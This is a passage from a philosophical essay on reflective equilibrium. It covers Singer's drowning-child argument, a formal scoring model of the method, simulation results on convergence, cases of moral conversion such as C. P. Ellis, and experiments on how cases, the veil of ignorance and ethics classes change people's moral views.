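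She can instead amend the principle. If she restricts it to people nearby, it fits both of her original judgements, but it also implies that she may ignore the button, which she doesn't believe. A limit on total sacrifice works better because it fits her judgement about the daily rescues and still requires her to give something.

She can also reject the principle, because she is surer that giving is optional than of anything so general. This is the Moorean shift again. She would then need another explanation of why she must save the child in the pond, or have to accept that duty without one.

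Singer considers the objection that his conclusion is too far from what people ordinarily think. He answers that he was not trying to describe ordinary moral thinking, so it can't count against his argument. If Ruth is using reflective equilibrium, she can't dismiss her own view about giving for that reason, because it is one of her considered judgements and has some weight.

Singer has a better reply, based on J. O. Urmson's suggestion that societies treat a rule as a duty when people could not live together without it. A society needs a rule against killing, but it can manage perfectly well if its members never help foreigners. So people would probably consider distant aid optional even if Singer were right, which makes the firmness of Ruth's judgement weak evidence against him. Urmson's suggestion is a background theory of the kind Daniels added to the method. But Ruth should ask whether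 it also weakens her judgement about the pond, since a society benefits when its members rescue each other.

She has now considered the main arguments but still has to weigh them, and informal descriptions of reflective equilibrium don't explain how.

### A formal model of the choice

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a version of the method that a computer can run, in response to the complaint that the method is too vague to assess. The model contains a fixed list of sentences about some topic, together with their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and it must be consistent. Her commitments may imply a contradiction, but they can't include both a sentence and its negation.

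Three scores, each between 0 and 1, measure how good her position is. Account measures how well the implications of her theory match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles and many implications. Faithfulness measures how much she has kept of the commitments she started with. The formulas are:

- Account: A = 1 − (d/N)²
- Systematicity: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²
- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (e/N)²

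N is the number of sentences, counting each sentence and its negation as one. To find d, we add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication of the theory that the person doesn't accept. The theory has p principles and c implications, counting the principles among the implications. To find e, we add 1 for every starting commitment that she now denies or has dropped. New commitments don't reduce faithfulness.

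Because the formulas square the mismatches, a single mismatch has little effect. With seven sentences, one commitment that the theory does not imply lowers account by 0.02, while three lower it by 0.18.

Faithfulness to the starting commitments is needed because a person could otherwise achieve perfect coherence by adopting any neat theory and believing whatever it implies. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, hold that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. Beisbart and colleagues take two reasons for faithfulness from their work. First, the starting commitments may have some initial credibility, meaning a reason to trust them apart from their fit with other beliefs. Second, they fix the topic, so someone who abandons all of them may no longer be answering the original question.

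The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = a·A + s·S + f·F

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues set a at 0.35, s at 0.55 and f at 0.10 in their main examples.

The person starts with her initial commitments and looks for the theory that gives the highest overall score with them. She then holds that theory fixed and looks for the commitments that give the highest score with it. She alternates between the two searches until neither produces a change. The resulting position is called a fixed point. She is bound to reach one, because she changes something only when this raises the score, and there are only finitely many positions.

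A fixed point need not be a global optimum, the paper's term for the best position overall. The paper calls a global optimum a full reflective equilibrium if its theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) applies the model to a small moral example based on an article by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A person starts with three judgements. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The example also includes the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies the judgements about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting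 the trolley.

Freivogel uses weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. If the person treats her three judgements as three separate principles, the formulas give a score of about 0.91. The single principle scores 0.94 even while she still believes the bystander may divert the trolley. So she adopts it, and in the next step she gives up that belief and reaches a full equilibrium with a score of 0.99.

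Many people would object that they are surer about diverting the trolley than about the principle. The model can't represent this difference because it counts every commitment equally. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge the omission and say weights for individual commitments would be easy to add.

A person in the model may even give up a judgement that nothing in her theory contradicts. In one abstract example, her theory has two principles, one of which covers only one commitment. She drops that principle to make the theory simpler, then drops the commitment because the theory no longer implies it. By the formulas, these two changes raise her score only from 0.987 to 0.992, and few people would abandon a considered judgement for so small a gain.

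### Ruth's decision in numbers

The following example is a simplified illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose Ruth starts with six judgements. Five are that she must pull the child out of the pond, call an ambulance for a stranger who collapses, throw a rope to a struggling swimmer, warn a neighbour whose house is on fire, and lead a lost toddler away from the road. The sixth is that giving to distant strangers is optional.

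Her old theory is a patchwork of separate rules that fits all six judgements. Singer's principle implies the five judgements about rescue and contradicts the one about giving. To keep the arithmetic simple, account and faithfulness fall in proportion to the number of mismatches, without squaring, so one mismatch in six gives a score of 5/6. The systematicity scores, 0.3 for the patchwork and 0.8 for Singer's principle, are made up. The last column uses the weights of Beisbart and colleagues.

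| Ruth's position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork, giving is optional | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.615 |
| Singer's principle, giving is optional | 5/6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.832 |
| Singer's principle, giving is a duty | 1 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 0.873 |

With these weights, Ruth accepts Singer's principle and then revises her judgement. Other weights could lead her to keep the patchwork. Compared with the fully revised position, the patchwork scores the same on account, 1/6 higher on faithfulness and 0.5 lower on systematicity. It therefore scores higher overall only if f/6 is greater than s/2, that is, if faithfulness weighs more than three times as much as systematicity.

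The middle row describes someone who agrees with Singer in general but still thinks she needn't give. Revising that judgement raises her score for account by 1/6 and lowers her score for faithfulness by 1/6, so she revises it only if account has more weight than faithfulness.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, study versions of the model without squaring and find the same threshold in general. They prove in an appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, that every global optimum is a full equilibrium if account outweighs faithfulness. If faithfulness outweighs account, the commitments in every global optimum are as faithful as possible to the starting ones. So in these versions, a person who cares more about faithfulness than account may take up a new principle, but she won't give up any of her starting judgements because of it.

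### What an offer adds

In the original model, the person examines every possible theory at each step, so nobody can offer her one that she hasn't considered. Real people can't examine every theory. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of Thomson's article that has 25 sentences. A person may accept each sentence, reject it or take no view, so there are 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) possible sets of commitments.

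They therefore also test a version in which the person changes her attitude to at most one sentence at each step. In the report's *Introduction*, they compare the possible positions to squares on a chessboard, where each row is a set of commitments and each column is a theory. Someone with unlimited powers sees the whole board. The person in the original model sees one full row or column at a time. The person who revises in small steps sees only nearby squares and stops when none of them is better than her own, even if a much better one lies farther away.

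Ruth's patchwork could easily be such a stopping place. Theories must be consistent, so she can't add Singer's principle while she keeps her rule that giving is optional. If she drops that rule first, her theory no longer supports her judgement about giving, and account falls. She might never reach Singer's principle by tidying up her own view, although it would score higher than the patchwork if someone gave it to her.

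Sometimes adopting the principle improves a person's position only if she also revises a judgement. Suppose Ruth's weights are 0.7 for account, 0.2 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, a combination that Freivogel also tried. Her patchwork scores 0.860. If she adopts Singer's principle but keeps her judgement about giving, her score falls to 0.843. If she revises the judgement but keeps the patchwork, it falls to 0.727. It rises, to 0.943, only if she changes both. Someone who revises her theory and her judgements in turn would refuse both changes, because each lowers the score on its own.

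An essay can lead her to consider both at once. Singer offers the principle, spells out what it implies about giving and suggests why her old judgement might be unreliable. Ruth can then compare two complete positions by her own standards, which she might never have done alone. (Whether a higher score is any sign of truth is a separate question.)

The model can represent an offer to someone who hadn't thought of a principle or had no time to look for it, but not to someone who lacked the necessary concepts, such as a person who has never heard of a veil of ignorance. That kind of offer adds new sentences, and the model's list of sentences is fixed.

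### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model on one structure of seven sentences, starting from 500 random sets of commitments. The simulated person reached a global optimum in 95 per cent of cases. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figure was 88 per cent.

In *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, Freivogel and Cacean tested a much wider range of conditions, with 576,000 combinations of starting commitments, arguments, weights and versions of the model. When the person could survey every theory or every set of commitments at each step, 73 to 76 per cent of fixed points were global optima. When she could change only one sentence at a time, the figure was between 33 and 54 per cent, and it fell as the number of sentences grew. People who revise their views in small steps may therefore often stop before reaching the best position available to them, and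 an offered principle could help them get there. But the longest list had only nine sentences and their negations, and Freivogel and Cacean warn against extending the results to larger ones.

The studies also examined whether different people end up agreeing. Singer was one of the first to object, in 1974, that they might not. Freivogel generated 13,000 random structures of seven sentences, each with two random sets of starting commitments, for 26,000 starting points in all. The person reached at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of these, and could reach only one in 10,440 of those cases. Two people starting from different commitments agreed much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person reached exactly one full equilibrium, only 648, or 27 per cent, reached the same one.

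Freivogel also counted how many pairs were compatible, meaning that someone could combine both sets of commitments without contradiction. The share rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end, and he concludes that the method promotes agreement to some extent. But many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with any other set. Part of the increase must therefore come from people removing their own contradictions rather than from their views converging.

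In another experiment, he ran the model on 30 structures, using all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments in each. Typically, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but many shared the same one, so there were only about 22 different equilibria. Yet in all 30 structures, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. If moral beliefs behave like this, one person could accept Singer's principle and another reject it without either misapplying the method.

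Baumgaertner and Lassiter reach a less hopeful result with a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Even when they guarantee that each person reaches an equilibrium and place numerous constraints on how people deliberate, they find it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

Freivogel's simulated people never talk to each other or react to each other's conclusions. His results show how far they agree when each reflects alone, but don't measure what happens when one person offers another a principle.

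### Who sets the weights

Ruth's decision depends on how much weight she gives to systematicity and faithfulness, and nobody has yet shown what the right weights are. According to Beisbart and colleagues, the method itself might require particular weights, the weights might depend on the topic, or each person might choose her own. They point out that if people choose their own, the method gives less specific advice and may seem quite arbitrary.

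Researchers have so far chosen weights for other reasons. Freivogel searched for a combination that would often produce full equilibria. That suits a study of full equilibria, but it doesn't show how much a person should care about simplicity. The choice of weights affects his results a good deal. With a weight of 0.55 on systematicity, 57 per cent of the final pairs were compatible, compared with only 23 per cent when he put 0.10 on systematicity and much more on faithfulness.

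The formula for systematicity gives any theory with only one principle a score of 1, however many cases it covers, because p − 1 is then zero. Freivogel and Cacean note this problem in their *Summary* and have looked at several alternatives, but none meets all six conditions they think such a measure should satisfy.

Ruth's example shows what can go wrong if systematicity counts for too much. Suppose someone offers her the principle that nobody ever has a duty to help a stranger, and that her neighbour counts as a stranger. The principle agrees with her judgement about giving and contradicts the other five. If she accepts it and revises all five, account is 1 and faithfulness is 1/6. Suppose its systematicity is 0.8, the same as that of Singer's principle. With the weights of Beisbart and colleagues, this callous position scores 0.807, which is less than Singer's 0.873 but well above the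 0.615 of her own patchwork. If she compared it only with her own position, she would accept it and conclude that she may leave the child in the pond.

She can rule this out by giving more weight to faithfulness. The patchwork beats the callous position if faithfulness weighs more than 0.6 times as much as systematicity, and it loses to Singer's principle if faithfulness weighs less than three times as much as systematicity. With weights between those limits, she accepts Singer's principle and rejects the callous one. That seems right to most of us, but we chose the limits because we already had a view about which principle she should accept.

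## Views that lie far from what a person already believes

Ruth could accept Singer's principle by giving up one of her six judgements, but C. P. Ellis gave up most of what he believed about race. In 1971 Ellis led the Ku Klux Klan in Durham, North Carolina, and opposed the desegregation of the city's schools. He agreed to co-chair ten days of public meetings about the schools with Ann Atwater, a black civil rights activist whom he hated. In an interview in Studs Terkel's *American Dreams: Lost and Found* (1980), Ellis recalls how he and Atwater discovered that his son and her daughter were both coming home in tears because teachers mocked their parents in class. He left the Klan after the meetings and later worked for a trade union with many black members.

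Other people have changed their moral views as much. *Narratives of Hope* (2008), a dissertation from Loyola University Chicago, draws on a collection of stories about such changes, identifies six classes of moral conversion and defines conversion as an "existential change" in the person. The stories show that people convert, but it is less clear whether reflective equilibrium could make a conversion rational, since the beliefs a person starts with count against the view he ends up with.

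### How much the starting beliefs count

The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that starting commitments have a presumption in their favour if they are credible enough to begin from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she worries a set of beliefs may fit together only because the person has ignored whatever didn't fit. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs, for example, can support one another perfectly. Commitments that he held before he built the theory, and for other reasons, tie his beliefs to something outside it. The presumption is weak, because although a person needs a reason to give up a starting commitment, that reason may come from a consideration she didn't find at all credible at first.

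Baumberger and Brun, who develop Elgin's account, describe a person's starting commitments as a "conservative" force on her position and her epistemic goals, such as simplicity, precision and explanatory power, as a "progressive" one. The goals give her a reason to move away from where she began. On their version, she can move a long way. She can alter the goals themselves, for example by accepting less precision in return for simpler principles. Enough of her final commitments must have some credibility apart from their coherence, but these need not be the ones she began with. A judgement that Ellis first made halfway through the meetings could therefore help to support his new position, whereas the faithfulness score in the formal model is based only on the old judgements.

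In *Balance and Refinement* (1993), Michael DePaul contrasts a stricter conservative reading of the method with a radical one, which he prefers. Carl Knight sets out the contrast in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. On the conservative reading, a person revises a judgement only to remove an incoherence among her beliefs, and her initial confidence in each belief determines which one she gives up. A machine could work out the revisions once she has listed her beliefs and how confident she is in each.

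Suppose we give the beliefs of a man like Ellis invented confidence scores out of ten. He is very sure that black people are to blame for the troubles of poor whites (9) and that the schools should stay separate (8). He is less sure that nobody should humiliate a child because of who her parents are (6), or that the city's powerful men use poor whites for their own ends (5). Someone offers him the principle that all the city's children have an equal claim to a good school. For simplicity, assume he must either reject the principle and keep only the first two beliefs, or accept it and keep only the other two. Rejecting it preserves 17 points of confidence and accepting it preserves 11, so a machine that preserves as much confidence as it can will reject the principle.

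On the radical reading, he may revise any judgement that reflection leads him to revise, however sure of it he was at the start. He does the same arithmetic as before, but with his current confidence instead of his initial confidence. If by the tenth day his confidence in the first two beliefs has fallen to 4 and 3, rejecting the principle preserves only 7 points, and he should accept it.

Knight agrees with DePaul that the conservative reading seems to assume we start with as much of the moral truth as we will ever have. This criticism is slightly unfair, because people can learn a lot by working out what their beliefs imply, as Ruth did. But someone who reasons this way never gets new evidence about morality, and if her starting beliefs are mostly wrong, making them consistent won't help much.

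Rawls seems closer to the radical reading. He treats firm convictions, such as those against racial discrimination and religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points", which a principle should fit unless the person finds reason to change them. He also says that a person's sense of justice may or may not undergo a "radical shift" after she considers the alternatives. DePaul thought the conservative reading was dominant, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the radical reading better fits what Rawls and Daniels wrote. Elgin allows radical changes too. The remaining disagreement is whether a starting judgement deserves a slight advantage over a later one.

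Giving existing convictions a slight advantage seems sensible, because a new conviction may come more from a persuasive speaker or an exhausting week than from anything the person has understood. Ellis could test his new conviction by waiting a few months to see whether he still held it.

### Unwelcome views that are close at hand

Some changes in moral view are smaller than they seem. *Fiction as a Kind of Philosophy* (Clark, 2002) discusses the biblical story of King David, who seduced Bathsheba and arranged her husband's death. The prophet Nathan told David about a rich man with many sheep who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David said that the rich man deserved to die, and Nathan replied that David was that man.

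David already believed that it is unjust for the powerful to take what little others have, but he hadn't applied this to himself. He judged the man in Nathan's story before he knew that he had anything to lose by the verdict, and Rawls requires considered judgements to be free of such self-interest. Even on the conservative reading, then, David could reach Nathan's conclusion, because a belief he was sure of implied it.

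Part of Ellis's change came from learning facts. He told Terkel about a city councillor who talked to him on the telephone at night but crossed the street to avoid him by day. Ellis came to think that the city's leaders were using the Klan, and that they got their way while poor black and white people fought each other. He could have worked this out without any new moral belief. Ten days with Atwater also gave him ordinary evidence against what he believed about black people. Neither step is a problem for the conservative reading, since facts can lower a person's confidence in a belief that depends on them.

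### Experience that changes the judge

DePaul thinks that experience can also change people's capacity to judge. They must therefore consider how their lives, and the literature, films and plays they know, have influenced that capacity, and try to ensure that it is neither naive nor corrupted. Friendships surely influence it too. Someone who has never depended on anyone's care may be naive about what a nurse owes a patient. A prison guard who has watched a hundred beatings may no longer see anything worth reporting in the next one. Both may reason correctly, and an argument may not help them, because its premises won't seem true to them.

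Clark finds the same difficulty in John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century theologian, who wrote that there is no "common measure between mind and mind". Newman thought people's characters affect which premises they accept. As a remedy, Clark proposes reading stories sympathetically, which can change how a premise seems to the reader. He admits this often fails, since professors of literature are not all exceptionally good people.

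Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. The film contains no philosophy, but it may correct for the limits of the experiences that have shaped his moral views. Knight concludes that people should seek out every available activity that may offset the biases in their upbringing.

But films can also make people worse. D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), which portrays Klansmen as heroes, moved its audiences and helped to inspire the revival of the Klan later that year. To decide whether a film has developed or corrupted his judgement, a viewer has to reflect on what has formed him, using that same judgement. A committed Klansman would probably say that Griffith's film had developed his judgement and that Knight's would corrupt it. Knight's rule doesn't solve this problem, because a person must already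 know which of his experiences were biased. For example, nobody thinks that a child of tolerant parents should watch Griffith's film to balance his upbringing.

John Stuart Mill has a similar problem in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He proposes to find out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. Some of them choose what he considers the lower pleasure, and he replies that they have lost the capacity for the higher one. He calls that capacity a "very tender plant", which hostile influences or lack of nourishment can kill. These two causes correspond closely to corruption and naivety. But if Mill disqualifies judges because they choose the lower pleasure, the agreement of the remaining judges can't support his view.

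One of DePaul's chapters models the warrant of moral beliefs on perception. An optician can test a person's eyesight without relying on it, because the optician knows which letters are on the chart. Ethics has no equivalent test, but some partial checks don't depend on the moral question at issue. Historians can show that Griffith misrepresented the period after the American Civil War. We can ask whether the prison guard still notices when a prisoner is in pain, and whether he can describe a beating as accurately as he could in his first week. If he can't, he has lost an ability he needs for judging beatings, whether or not they are justified.

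So the distinction between development and corruption is only partly circular. The checks work when an experience has given someone false beliefs or made them less observant, but they don't help when two people have lived through the same war, remember it accurately and disagree about whether fighting is ever right. Each can call the other corrupted, but neither can show this in a way the other must accept.

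### Recognising an experience without having a word for it

A person may lack the concept she needs to state a view but already have most of what supports it. Miranda Fricker discusses such a case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller. Carmita Wood worked for eight years in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University. A distinguished professor would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started using the stairs and developed pains in her back and neck. She asked for a transfer and left when she didn't get one. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left her job. She was ashamed and didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and her claim failed.

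In 1975 Wood told her story to a group of women at the university. They found that each of them had experienced something similar and had never told anyone. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for the behaviour to put on the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but none seemed right because they wanted a term that covered a range of persistent behaviour, some of it subtle. Then someone suggested "sexual harassment", and they agreed at once.

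The names the women turned down are good evidence that they were recognising something and not just adopting a slogan. "Coercion", for example, doesn't cover a man who touches his assistant without threatening her. Like the boy in the *Meno*, the women knew enough about the answer to reject wrong candidates before they had the right one.

The recognition seems to have come from several earlier judgements. Wood had judged the professor's particular acts unwelcome and worth avoiding, which is why she took the stairs. The women presumably also believed that nobody should have to put up with such treatment to keep a job. When they compared their stories, they judged the incidents alike. But they had lacked a way to think of the incidents as a single kind of wrong, rather than as flirting, bad luck or a private embarrassment.

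Rawls would have excluded some of these judgements, since he sets aside those that people make hesitantly or when upset. In Knight's example of how this can go wrong, two principles each imply verdicts on the same ten cases. A person accepts all ten verdicts of the first principle, but hesitantly, and is completely sure of one verdict of the second. If she discards her hesitant judgements before she begins, the second principle will fit her remaining judgements better, although the first does better in nine of the ten cases. Knight claims only that she should be free to weigh all her judgements, not that she must end up with the first principle. Someone in Wood's position, with many hesitant judgements about incidents at work and one firm belief that flirting is harmless, would have good reason to agree with him.

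Fricker calls the women's difficulty a hermeneutical injustice. Their society lacked a concept they needed to understand their own experience, partly because women had little say in forming its shared concepts. The professor lacked the concept too, but lacking it didn't hurt him.

For a male colleague who thought of such behaviour as harmless fun, the new concept was much further from what he already believed. He had not had these experiences himself and would have had to rely on what women told him. But he may have believed that a manager shouldn't humiliate a man who can't afford to resign, and someone could have argued from that belief. How far away a view is therefore depends on the judgements a person already has.

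### Assessing an outlook before one has it

L. A. Paul describes a harder problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul imagines someone who has a chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all become vampires and love it, but they say she can't understand what it is like until she becomes one too. The usual way to make a decision is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, but she has no idea what value to give to life as a vampire. Her friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, since they now have the tastes of vampires. Paul thinks people face the same problem when they decide whether to have a first child.

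A distant moral outlook can look similar. Before the meetings, Ellis couldn't have known how the world would seem to him after he became friends with Atwater. He could have asked people who had left the Klan whether they were glad they did, but people who had joined it were glad of their choice too.

The comparison is imperfect because Paul is concerned with choices that depend on what an experience will be like, and sets aside those that moral considerations settle. The reasons for giving every child a good school don't depend on what it is like to believe in equality. People can follow an argument for a moral view they find alien, as philosophy students often do. Paul's problem arises in ethics only when a person needs an experience to understand a moral reason. For example, someone who has never looked after a child may hear parents say they don't regard broken nights as a sacrifice, without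 really understanding what the parents mean.

Agnes Callard replies in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often come to value something gradually, by working at it, and not through a single decision. A student who takes a music appreciation class in the hope of coming to love classical music can't yet act out of love for it. But she isn't there only for an easy grade either, because then she would have no reason to mind if the music kept boring her. Callard calls her reason proleptic because it anticipates a better reason that she doesn't yet fully have. It appeals to the person she is now but also reflects the person she is trying to become. For example, she may promise herself chocolate if she listens to the end of a symphony, knowing that the chocolate only stands in for the better reason.

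Someone can approach a moral view in the same way. Ellis agreed to the meetings only to speak for his own side. But once he began to see Atwater's troubles as similar to his own, he could keep talking to her in order to understand something he had only partly grasped.

Callard's account explains how a person can move towards a distant outlook without acting blindly, but it doesn't guarantee that the outlook is worth having. A young man may sense something fine in the brotherhood of the Klan and work hard to feel it more fully. Like the music student, he has a partial grasp of a value, or thinks he has. The best protection may be that aspiration takes time, which lets people check their progress. If the music student's only reason to listen after a year is still the chocolate, she should consider giving up. The young man can ask whether he understands the people around him, including those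 the Klan attacks, better than he did before.

### Where reasons are enough

Reasons can be enough for a person to accept even a view that seems very distant, provided that he has some judgements that support it and can learn the relevant facts. He may hold those judgements hesitantly, as some of the Cornell women probably did, or have avoided applying them to himself, as David had. He may also reach the view by several short steps, each giving him a reason for the next.

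Reasons alone can't bring a person to accept a view if the argument for it depends on a premise that seems false to him and no fact would change his mind. Something else, such as a friendship, a novel or years of practice, first has to change how the premise seems to him. Only then can he accept the view because of the reasons for it. This doesn't make his acceptance irrational, but he can't cite those reasons to explain why he was right to undergo the change.

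One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what a convert could say to the people he has left behind. Ellis could tell other Klansmen about the councillor who crossed the street, and about who gained when poor people fought each other. They could check this without first giving up any of their moral beliefs. If all he could tell them was that they would understand after ten days with Atwater, he might still be right, but they would have to take his word for it or meet her.

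## Experiments on offering people moral cases, principles and arguments

C. P. Ellis learned new facts, heard arguments and made a friend during his ten days of meetings, so we can't tell from his story which of these changed his mind. Experiments can separate such influences. Researchers give one group a moral case, a principle or an argument, give a similar group something else, and compare the groups' views afterwards. Most experiments measure only whether views changed, but a few also give evidence about whether people changed their views because of the reasons they saw, as endorsement requires.

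### How cases and arguments change people's views

If people seek reflective equilibrium, they should revise either a principle or a judgement when they notice that the two conflict. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested this in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, using a case in which killing one patient would provide organs to save five. Almost everyone thinks killing the patient would be wrong, yet most people also strongly agree that, in matters of life and death, we should always take "whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

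The researchers recruited 195 people online and had them judge six short stories. One group read the transplant case last, and the other never saw it. Everyone then rated six statements, including the principle about saving the most lives, on a slider without numbers. This made their answers hard to remember, which mattered because 67 participants rated the principle again about six hours later.

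The people who had read the transplant case agreed less with the principle. Among those who came back, the groups' averages differed by 0.79 standard deviations straight after the stories and by 0.59 six hours later. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there would be about a 71 per cent chance at first, and a 66 per cent chance later, that a randomly chosen person who hadn't read the case would agree with the principle more than a randomly chosen person who had. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

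In a second experiment, with 117 people in the final analysis, the same figure was about 80 per cent both immediately and after six hours. Horne and colleagues also added two groups who first rated the principle after six hours. For them the figure was 67 per cent, so people seem to have lowered their opinion of the principle before anyone asked them about it.

Participants in these experiments revised the belief they were presumably less sure of, although nobody pointed out the conflict or argued for giving up the principle. Most people would similarly change the rule about lying after thinking about the armed man at the door. The researchers contrast this with a 1979 study in which people on both sides of the death penalty debate treated evidence against their view as support for it. They suggest that people resist evidence from outside more than they resist a conflict between two of their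 own beliefs. If they are right, counterexamples should meet less resistance than outside evidence, since a counterexample works only by bringing out such a conflict.

The change may be smaller than it looks, though. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". The transplant case may only have shown these participants what the sentence covers, so they rejected a principle they had never really held. Only about a third of the participants returned for the second session, and six hours is a short time over which to test whether a moral belief lasts.

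A veil of ignorance works differently, because it gives people a way of judging cases. In the trolley case with the man on the bridge, a person behind the veil doesn't know whether she will be that man or one of the five on the track. She has a five in six chance of surviving if someone pushes the man, and a one in six chance if nobody does.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People who had first reasoned behind the veil made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, in a medical dilemma, when choosing a policy for self-driving cars, and when deciding whether real money should go to a more or a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues attribute this to impartial thinking. They found that anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a first answer), reasoning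 about probabilities, and the general effect of taking other people's perspectives could not explain it.

The participants reasoned behind the veil of ignorance before making their choices, so their answer behind the veil may have served as a new considered judgement that they adjusted their other answers to fit. If so, within a few minutes they learned a concept that most of them could not have invented and used it to revise their views.

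The method can also move people against their own interests. When hospitals were short of ventilators during the pandemic, one proposal was to favour younger patients, who had more years of life to gain, and another was to treat patients in order of arrival. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people which policy they would prefer if they didn't know whether they were young or old. The question made participants more willing to favour the young, both in a study of 414 people and in a replication with 1,276. Older participants, who had opposed that policy, supported it behind the veil. Rawls wanted the veil to make this sort of correction, since he excludes judgements that people make out of self-interest.

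But the veil doesn't always lead people towards the greatest total benefit. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. Those behind the veil more often chose to have it help the worst-off member first, which is closer to Rawls's conclusion. The two results are compatible, because saving five people instead of one is a different problem from deciding whom to help first. Together, they show that the veil supports no single principle. Someone who offers the veil to others can influence what they accept by choosing the problem they apply it to.

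All these experiments were short, and most of the choices were hypothetical. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) looked instead at what students bought to eat after an ordinary philosophy class. They assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Both groups read an article, could watch a related video, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant.

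In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. In both groups, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat before the class. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent for the others. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, which reported the findings before publication, adds that the students showed no sign of returning to their old habits during the two months of monitoring.

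A fall of seven percentage points means that about one purchase in fourteen changed. That effect is small, though large for an hour or two of teaching, and it was measured from purchases rather than students' own reports. Jalil and colleagues also found in 2020 that students bought less meat after hearing arguments against eating it.

The cause of the change is less clear. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most, since classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned being vegetarian. He thought the video came second and rational argument last, while his two co-authors thought argument might have played a bigger part. The magazine also quotes the psychologist Nina Strohminger, who wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups.

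In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism". Rachels argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, that factory farming causes a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. Half the students also watched a campaign video with footage from factory farms, which let the researchers test the video's effect separately. A few days later, 54 per cent of the students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, up from 37 per cent before the class, and the video made no difference to this figure.

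That counts against the idea that shocking footage caused most of the effect. It doesn't show how much was due to Rachels's argument, because every student also spent 50 minutes discussing it with other people. To separate the two, researchers could have some students read the argument without discussing it and others discuss meat with vegetarians without reading it.

### Whether people accept a view because of the reasons for it

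Experimenters can test whether reasons decide what people accept by changing something that isn't a reason, such as the order in which a person hears the bridge case and the diverted trolley case. The order makes no difference to how the two cases compare, so if it changes her judgments, something besides the reasons has affected her.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this on professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They used cases that bear on three disputed questions:

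- whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect (the doctrine of the double effect answers yes)
- whether it is worse to do harm than to let it happen
- whether luck affects blame, for example when two drivers are equally reckless but only one of them hits a child

The order of the cases affected all three groups by similar amounts. In trolley cases, people who first consider pushing the man tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly than they otherwise would, but considering the diversion first doesn't make people much more lenient about pushing. So people who begin with the push judge the two cases more alike.

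The philosophers then said whether they accepted the general principles, and their answers also depended substantially on the order of the cases. A philosopher who has just judged the two trolley cases much alike has less reason to accept the doctrine of the double effect, which explains why they differ. If she fitted the principle to her latest judgements, she would be following one half of Rawls's procedure, but the order in which she happened to see the cases would affect her theory. A person's final view is path dependent when it depends on the order in which she considered cases and principles.

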